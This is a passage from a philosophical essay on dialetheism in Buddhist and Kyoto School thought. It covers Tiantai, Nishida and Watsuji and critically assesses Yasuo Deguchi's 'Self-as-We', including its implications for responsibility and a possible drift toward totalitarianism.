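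Tom Tillemans, another specialist in Buddhist philosophy, offers a more limited dialetheism. He accepts that some early Mahayana texts assert both a statement and its denial, but he does not think they ever join the two in a single assertion. A Buddhist could then say "there are beings to save" and "there are no beings to save" without holding the theory that reality is contradictory. Tillemans thinks this suits Nāgārjuna, whose aim was to stop people from clinging to theories. Deguchi, Garfield and Priest reply that if both statements are true, there is no principled reason to deny their conjunction.

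That answer is hard to reject if the two statements are true in the same sense. If a teacher makes them to different pupils, or from different standpoints, there is a good reason not to join them, but there may also be no contradiction. The limited version therefore risks becoming either the full version or ordinary consistency.

Takashi Yagisawa proposed that the contradictions are true only in impossible worlds. Deguchi, Garfield and Priest accept that there are such worlds but insist that the claims about emptiness concern the actual world. Tanaka later asked, in *On Nāgārjuna's Ontological and Semantic Paradox* (2016), whether Garfield and Priest's reading of Nāgārjuna is coherent on its own terms.

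### The two truths in China

Deguchi, Garfield and Priest, joined by Robert Sharf, a scholar of Chinese and Japanese Buddhism, extended the argument to East Asia. In *What Can't be Said* (2021), they trace paradox from the Daoist classics through several Buddhist schools to the Kyoto School, and claim that many East Asian philosophers embraced it because they thought reality itself was paradoxical. In their project statement for the John Templeton Foundation, they aimed to show that these thinkers reached this conclusion by reasoning, rather than by a mystical refusal to reason.

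Priest suggested to Tricycle that Asian philosophers were more open to contradiction because nobody with Aristotle's authority had argued against it. This can only be part of the explanation, because India had influential logicians of its own. Deguchi and colleagues grant that contradiction became less acceptable after two of them, Dignāga and Dharmakīrti. Priest also thinks that Daoism, which is full of paradoxes, made Chinese Buddhists less afraid of them.

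Deguchi's chapter in the book is about the two truths in the Sanlun and Tiantai schools, which both developed Nāgārjuna's ideas in sixth-century China. The leading Sanlun thinker, Jizang (549–622), arranged the two truths in four levels. At the first level, it is conventionally true that things exist and ultimately true that they are empty. At the second, this contrast is conventional, and the ultimate truth is that things are neither existent nor empty. At the third, the contrast between having two sides and having none is also conventional. At the fourth, all the earlier teachings are conventional, and the ultimate is beyond words and thought.

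At each level, the previous ultimate truth becomes a conventional one. The fourth level is supposed to end the series, but it too is put into words, so by Jizang's procedure it should also become conventional. Sanlun thus arrives at the paradox of expressibility by repeatedly denying every position someone might hold on to. One can also read the series as a treatment, with each level curing an attachment to the one before. Jizang's view that the two truths are ways of teaching, not two kinds of reality, gives some support to this reading.

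Zhiyi (538–597), who founded Tiantai, added a third truth. A cup is empty, and it exists provisionally as a cup. The third or "middle" truth is that its emptiness and provisional existence are inseparable. Zhiyi compares the three truths to a mirror's brightness, its images and the mirror itself. He says they are "not three but three", and both integrated and disintegrated. Jizang's series leads to something nobody can say, whereas Zhiyi's contradiction concerns how the truths are related. He reaches it by arguing that each truth contains the other two while remaining distinct from them.

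Brook Ziporyn, a scholar of Tiantai, thinks that Tiantai goes further than dialetheism. He argues that the school identifies conventional with ultimate truth, and that a conventional truth is whatever helps to end suffering. Ending suffering means letting go of all views, so a true view must undermine itself, like a raft that people leave behind after crossing a river. Ziporyn concludes that every statement is contradictory and therefore true.

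In *Two Plus One Equals One* (2013), Deguchi, Garfield and Priest reply that a statement can have an effect without sharing the effect's character. Shouting "silence!" may end a conversation, but the shout is not contradictory. "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" is a conventional truth, and it is consistent. If every statement were true, the doctrines that Buddhists reject would be as true as their own.

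Deguchi and colleagues also deny that Tiantai treats the two truths as identical, because identical things share all their properties and the later Tiantai thinker Zhanran gives the truths different roles. When Zhiyi calls the truths "both one and different", they take him to mean that the truths are alike in some respects and unlike in others. Yet they accept "both integrated and disintegrated" as a probable true contradiction, because they cannot see how integration could have different aspects. It surely can, since a band may play together perfectly while its members keep separate bank accounts. Their reading of the first phrase may therefore fit the second too.

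Hans-Rudolf Kantor, a specialist in Chinese Buddhism, explains such language differently. In a 2013 Tiantai issue of the Taiwanese journal 華梵人文學報 (*Huafan Journal of Humanities*), he treats contradiction and ambiguity in Chinese texts of this tradition as rhetorical strategies that help readers become detached. A contradiction could do this whether or not it was true, so its usefulness in practice is not evidence for dialetheism.

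### Nishida's contradictory identity

Nishida used the term "absolutely contradictory self-identity" for the structure of a world that is both one and many. He arrived at this idea by asking what the world must be like if individuals act in it and produce something new. If the world is fundamentally one, individuals are only parts that the whole determines, and they cannot really act. If it is fundamentally many, as in Leibniz's theory of self-contained substances, individuals cannot affect one another. Nishida concluded that the world must be one and many at once, and that each exists only by negating itself and becoming the other.

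Deguchi and Fujikawa (2021) attribute two contradictions to Nishida in *Dialetheism in the Work of Nishida Kitarō*. The first is that the self must be knowable as an object and cannot be known as one. When I think about myself, the self I am thinking about is an object of thought, but the self doing the thinking is not. The second is that the self both is and is not identical to the world, and both is and is not identical to itself.

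Deguchi models this structure with three layers: the world, individual selves and material things. The relation between them is a kind of identity that does not carry over from one pair to the next. Ordinary identity does carry over. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, and Samuel Clemens is the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, then Mark Twain is the author of *Huckleberry Finn*. Priest's logic allows exceptions. As Shores explains, Priest defines identity as a match on every property:

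x = y if and only if, for every property P, Px ≡ Py

The sign ≡ means that the two statements match, which they do if both are true or both are false. Suppose there is only one property, P, and three things:

| | Is it P? | Is it not P? |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no |
| b | yes | yes |
| c | no | yes |

Since a and b are both P, they match, and a = b. Since b and c are both not P, they match as well, and b = c. But a is only P and c is only not P, so a = c is false.

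The contradictory thing in the middle, b, is also not identical to a, because a is P and b is not P. It is not even identical to itself, because it is both P and not P, although it is also identical to itself. This fits Deguchi and Fujikawa's account of Nishida well if b is the self, a is the world and c is a material thing. The self is then identical to the world and to the thing, without making the world identical to the thing. Nishida similarly says of moving a water bottle that in acting on the thing I deny myself and become it.

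Shores notes that in Priest's logic, a chain of matching statements can break only if the middle statement is both true and false. Identity therefore works normally among consistent things.

It is less clear that the relation should be called "identity". *Leibnizian Identity and Paraconsistent Logic* argues that Priest's definition does not capture Leibniz's idea that identical things share all their properties, and that a correct version would be transitive. The example shows why someone might think the definition fails to capture that idea, since b has the property of being not P and a lacks it.

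Deguchi's own work contains a related difficulty. He and his co-authors argue against Ziporyn that the Tiantai truths are not identical, because what is true of one is not always true of the other. But in the example, "a = b" and "b is not P" are true while "a is not P" is false, so by the same standard the relation in the Nishida model is not identity either. They could drop that standard and still answer Ziporyn, because if identical things can differ in this way, he cannot infer that ultimate truth has every feature of conventional truth.

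### Is a "WE" contradictory?

This work gives Self-as-We a method, which Deguchi calls "analytic Asian philosophy". When he and his co-authors restate a difficult text as an argument, a critic can say exactly where it fails, as Siderits and Ziporyn did. A critic can do the same with Self-as-We. Deguchi's argument for the WE-turn does not need dialetheism, so a reader who thinks that no contradiction is true can accept it.

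Commentators do find a limited contradiction in the "WE", which is supposed to take on opposite traits from its members. A "WE" with a conscious rider and an unconscious bicycle would then be both conscious and unconscious. But groups do not generally inherit their members' traits. A choir with tall and short singers is not both tall and short. Deguchi says that the "I" feels pain and the "WE" does not, so he cannot hold that every trait passes from the members to the "WE".

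Being both one and many does not in itself make a "WE" contradictory. It is one system and many agents, just as a pack of cards is one pack and fifty-two cards. "One" and "many" apply in different respects, which resolves the apparent contradiction by the test that Deguchi uses on Buddhist texts.

A dialetheist might ask what makes the many agents of the "WE" one thing. In his book *One* (2014), Priest argues that an extra part cannot hold the other parts together, because something would then have to hold that part to the rest, and so on without end. He proposes that what unifies a thing is identical to each of its parts, although the parts are not identical to one another. Deguchi's simpler answer is that the agents belong together because a particular action needs all of them. This may not satisfy someone looking for a deeper kind of unity, but his minimalism is meant to avoid having to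 provide one.

A contradiction could still arise between the "I" and the "WE". Deguchi denies that they are identical because only the "I" feels pain. In Priest's logic, this difference proves that they are not identical, but it does not by itself rule out that they are also identical. To rule that out, Deguchi has to add that "the 'WE' feels pain" is simply false, and not both true and false. He has good reason to add this, since he holds that a "WE" has no mind. Nishida says that the self and the world are both identical and different. Deguchi has done more than most to give that claim a precise sense, but he does not make the same claim about the "I" and the "WE".

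## Nishida and Watsuji on the individual and the whole

Nishida and Watsuji Tetsurō (1889–1960) both asked how a person can belong to a larger whole and still act as an individual. Deguchi names Nishida in his account of the origins of Self-as-We. In his 2018 talk, he links the holistic self to the true self that Nishida studied, and he later co-wrote a chapter on Nishida's contradictions. The evidence for Watsuji's influence is weaker. Deguchi cites him in neither the 2023 chapter nor the 2025 statement, and it is commentators who compare Deguchi with Watsuji.

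### Nishida's acting self

Nishida wanted to describe the world in which a person is born, acts and dies. He complained that philosophers describe the world as if they were looking at it from outside. One of his examples is a carpenter who decides how to cut a plank as she works on it. She sees the grain as something to work along, and each cut shows her more of the wood and changes what she does next. Nishida called this active intuition. People see things by acting on them, and what they see moves them to act.

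Nishida thought the whole world develops in this way. People make things, and those things then shape people, as when a carpenter grows up among houses that earlier carpenters built. He used this idea to reject two kinds of determinism. He thought nobody could make anything new if the past fixed the present, as in a machine, or if a final goal did. He concluded that past and future meet and oppose each other in the present, and that neither settles what happens there. A determinist could reply that a chair can be new even if earlier events made it inevitable.

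However, Nishida argued in his essay "I and Thou" and in lectures, both from 1932, that making things is not enough to make me a person, and that I become one only by recognising another person, a "Thou". Another person can answer me, whereas a plank can only resist the carpenter working on it.

Critics have often accused Nishida of dissolving the self into other people. Kumagai (2005), in *西田他者論における転回* ("The Turn in Nishida's Theory of the Other"), thinks this criticism is fair for Nishida's earlier work but not for what came after "I and Thou". In that essay Nishida moved from sympathy, in which two people become one, to response, in which they remain two and answer each other. Kumagai grants that the essay still gives the critics some support.

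Nishida derived obligation from this relation. Kant based moral demands on each person's own reason. Nishida agreed with him that persons must recognise one another, but added that I find the other within myself. The other person's claim is already part of what makes me an "I", so what I ought to do is neither a rule that someone imposes on me nor merely something I want.

Nishida's argument is obscure, and even on a generous reading it is incomplete. A blackmailer recognises his victim as a person, since he relies on her shame and fear of exposure, yet he still wrongs her. Nishida may be right that nobody becomes a person without others, but he needs a further reason why we must treat them well.

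### Watsuji's betweenness

Watsuji taught at Kyoto alongside Nishida before moving to Tokyo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watsuji Tetsurō* finds Kyoto School influence in his ideas of emptiness and contradiction, but adds that he formulated them in his own way and worked mainly on ethics.

In his major work, *Ethics* (1937–1949), Watsuji emphasizes the Japanese word for a human being, *ningen*, which combines the characters for "person" and "between". As Huang Ping (2019) explains in *「甘え」の倫理学的意義* ("The Ethical Significance of *Amae*"), Watsuji thought this word best expressed that a human being is both individual and social. He called the relations people live in *aidagara*, or "betweenness". For example, a teacher and her pupils have those roles only because of their relation to each other. Krueger (2019), in *Watsuji's Phenomenology of Aidagara*, applies the idea to mental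 illness, which suggests that betweenness concerns how people experience themselves as well as the roles they occupy.

For Watsuji, the individual and social sides of a person arise by negating each other. A daughter who refuses to join the family business, for example, becomes an individual by refusing, so she needs a family to refuse. If she later takes on the business by choice, she gives up some of her independence, and the business survives only because its members do this. Because neither the individual nor the group exists on its own, Watsuji called both empty. Mayeda, in *Shedding Dōgen's Light on Betweenness*, finds an outline of this scheme in Watsuji's earlier book on Dōgen, including the idea that emptiness makes the relation between self and other possible.

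Watsuji also thought ethics requires this movement to continue. In his view, a person must break away to become an individual, but is at fault if they never return.

A passage in Watsuji's book on climate, *Fūdo* (1935), sounds much like Self-as-We. When neighbours greet each other with a remark about the cold, Watsuji writes, they feel the cold together, as an "I" that is "we" and a "we" that is "I". The wording is Hegel's, and it equates "I" with "we", which Deguchi rejects. For Deguchi, only the "I" can feel cold, since a "WE" feels nothing. Watsuji's "we" also consists of people who come to understand themselves through a climate they share, whereas Deguchi counts the air itself as a member. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that Deguchi took his view from Watsuji.

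### Contradiction or incapability

Two commentators in the *Open Philosophy* issue compare Deguchi with Nishida in detail. They find that both philosophers defend a holistic, bodily and non-dual self and reach it by asking what it is to act.

Nishida starts from the claim that the self and the world are contradictory. He thinks people can notice this in the most ordinary activities, but the claim is hard to test, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted his holistic self. Deguchi starts from the first incapability thesis, which people can check against their own experience, and then adds one assumption at a time. A reader can accept the thesis without concluding that the self is "WE". Nishida also needs a theory of time and space because he wants to know what acting ultimately is, whereas Deguchi leaves such questions to his readers.

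The commentators ask which starting point is more fundamental. Nishida could say that nobody acts alone because every action already involves a contradictory relation between the actor and the world. This would explain Deguchi's thesis, but it is much less certain than the thesis itself. A cyclist clearly needs air, for example, but it is far from obvious that contradiction is the reason. Deguchi therefore loses little by leaving contradiction out of his argument.

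The commentators think Deguchi loses more when he turns to ethics. They complain that contradiction is only an added feature of his "WE". In Nishida's system, contradiction operates at every stage, whereas Deguchi's "WE" is already complete before anyone observes that it unites members with opposite traits.

Deguchi can agree with the complaint. In the 2025 statement, he calls the "WE" "simultaneously vague and distinct", but he means only that it has a definite boundary that nobody can find, so he doesn't need a true contradiction there. The complaint has more force against his hope of reviving a non-dual self, because he keeps the self but drops most of what made it non-dual.

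Another criticism concerns conflicting values. In a 1935 lecture, Nishida denied that Eastern culture is an undeveloped form of Western culture. He said that each develops by taking in the other without turning into it. The commentators read him as explaining why opposed values need each other, and they object that Deguchi just takes such conflicts as given. Judging what is good is an action, so it requires a "WE", but that "WE" need not include people who disagree with the judgment.

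Deguchi's texts allow a partial reply. He says that a "WE" can include even people who want to hinder an action, as long as the action needs something from them. His standard of a soft "WE" also rules out forcing particular values on its members. He therefore has a rule for handling disagreement, but no theory of where disagreement comes from. Nishida's theory might not help much in practice anyway. Catholics and Protestants, for example, fought for more than a century after the Reformation even though they defined their doctrines partly against each other.

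The commentators' most serious criticism is that no real conflict between "I" and "WE" can arise in Deguchi's philosophy. Watsuji's individual opposes her community, and Kant's autonomous person can refuse what everyone around her demands. They find no such "I" among Deguchi's four layers. If a conflict did arise, they argue, Deguchi could treat the rebellious "I" only as a fiction, like the hero of a life story.

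This overlooks the part that the "I" always has in final decisions. But when a cyclist refuses to ride, there is no ride, and so no "WE" that rides. Her refusal is a different action with its own "WE". She never opposes the "WE" of the action she is performing, so the commentators are right to that extent.

When Deguchi uses "WE" for a society, the "I" and the "WE" can conflict, since an "I" can try to soften a hard "WE" from within. A society may last for centuries, while the system behind a bicycle ride disappears when the ride ends. Deguchi's argument about action supports only the short-lived kind of "WE". He doesn't explain how a citizen's relation to her country follows from a cyclist's relation to her bicycle, though much of his ethics depends on that inference.

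### From acting to being responsible

The same commentators doubt that facts about who acts can settle who is responsible. People could still hold individual riders responsible even if "we" ride the bicycle, and even if the autonomous individual were a fiction.

Deguchi argues in the 2023 chapter that whoever performs an action is responsible for it, so if the "WE" performs it, the "WE" is responsible. He divides the responsibility among the members according to what kind of agent each one is and how much it affected the outcome. If a cyclist injures a pedestrian, the rider bears the largest share because the rider is an intentional and moral agent. If a faulty part contributed to the accident, someone must replace it, and if a stone did, someone must clear it from the road. Deguchi regards these steps as ways of holding the part and the stone accountable.

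But people often separate the doer from the person responsible. A toddler who knocks over a vase is not to blame, while an employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused. Deguchi needs a reason to override these practices, and the claim that "WE" is the doer is not one. Calling the stone accountable also changes very little, because people would move it anyway.

Deguchi also says that it does not matter how autonomous an agent was when the action began. But a cyclist pushed into a pedestrian may do as much harm as one who hits a pedestrian on purpose, and few people would blame them equally. Deguchi can distinguish the two by their intentions, since he gives intentional agents more responsibility, but this contradicts his claim to judge only by consequences.

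His account works better as advice to look for causes beyond the culprit. If poverty helped cause a crime in a neighbouring town, he says, other citizens have a responsibility to do something about it. That is sensible, and one can accept it without thinking that those citizens took part in the crime.

### The totalitarian "WE"

Another contributor to the *Open Philosophy* issue sees a political danger in Self-as-We. This critic argues that Deguchi inherits the Kyoto School's view that relations precede subjects, and that if the "WE" comes first, the "I" is subordinate to it and someone has to decide who "we" are. The critic prefers to think of people and their relations as forming together, so that neither comes first.

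The critic's worry has a precedent in the history of the Japanese word *kyōsei*, "living together". During the war, people used it alongside a word for dying together to encourage sacrifice for the nation. It now refers to fair relations with others, including minorities, animals and the environment.

The formula I ∈ WE = Self does not support the charge that "WE" comes first. In set theory, a set's members determine which set it is, so replacing one gives a different set. On this reading, the "I" helps to make the "WE" what it is. Deguchi also says that "I" and "WE" are indispensable to each other, which is close to the critic's position. The critic could point to Deguchi's remark that a "WE" has been with the "I" from the beginning, but this is compatible with the two arising together.

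But being indispensable does not protect anyone from a bad "WE". Plantation owners needed their slaves but did not treat them better because of it. The formula also requires only that a "WE" contain some "I". The cyclist is indispensable to her own ride, but if her government exiled her as a dissident, her society would still be a "WE" because it would have millions of other citizens.

Besides relying on indispensability, Deguchi says in a 2023 book on AI that all members of a "WE" share a duty to make it less totalitarian. The critic asks whether victims share this duty, since a man who beats his wife could then tell her that they are jointly responsible for improving their household. Deguchi varies responsibility for an accident according to each member's role, but the critic objects that he does not vary this duty in the same way. The critic also suspects that a moral demand on every member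 could itself become totalitarian.

Deguchi could reply by separating blame for a wrong from a duty to prevent the next one, as his example of poverty and crime already suggests. The wife would then bear no blame, but she would still have a duty, and she may be the person least able to carry it out. He would do better to assign the duty according to each member's power to change things. Nearly all of it would then fall on the husband, and some on neighbours, police and courts. This would fit his practice of weighting responsibility, but he would have to give up the idea that no member is ever exempt.

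Nishida and Watsuji both used their ideas about the whole for political purposes during the war. In 1943 Nishida wrote a text on a "new world order" for people close to the government, applying his idea of a world that is both one and many to the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for its wartime empire. He also warned against imperialism, and scholars still disagree about whether he was supporting the war or trying to change its aims. At a round table in 1949, the philosopher Matsumura Kazuto called Nishida's thought an ethics that made people submit to fascist aggression.

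Watsuji's *Ethics* describes a series of communities from the family to the state. In its 1942 volume, he called on citizens to sacrifice themselves for the state. He revised that volume after Japan's defeat and came to support the new constitution's renunciation of war.

Watsuji's example complicates the complaint that Deguchi leaves no room for conflict between "I" and "WE", because room for conflict protects the individual only if she is also free to stay apart from the group. Watsuji thought the individual exists by opposing the group, but he also expected her to return to it, and when the state is the highest community, it has the strongest claim on her.

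Deguchi does not arrange communities in a series leading up to the state. A bicycle ride in Kyoto may need rubber from Thailand, so a "WE" often crosses national borders. A government could still exploit his premise by telling citizens that they can do nothing without the nation and therefore owe it everything. The first incapability thesis does not rule this out, but Deguchi's separate standard that a good "WE" must be soft does. He supports that standard mainly by appealing to the wide agreement that totalitarianism is bad.
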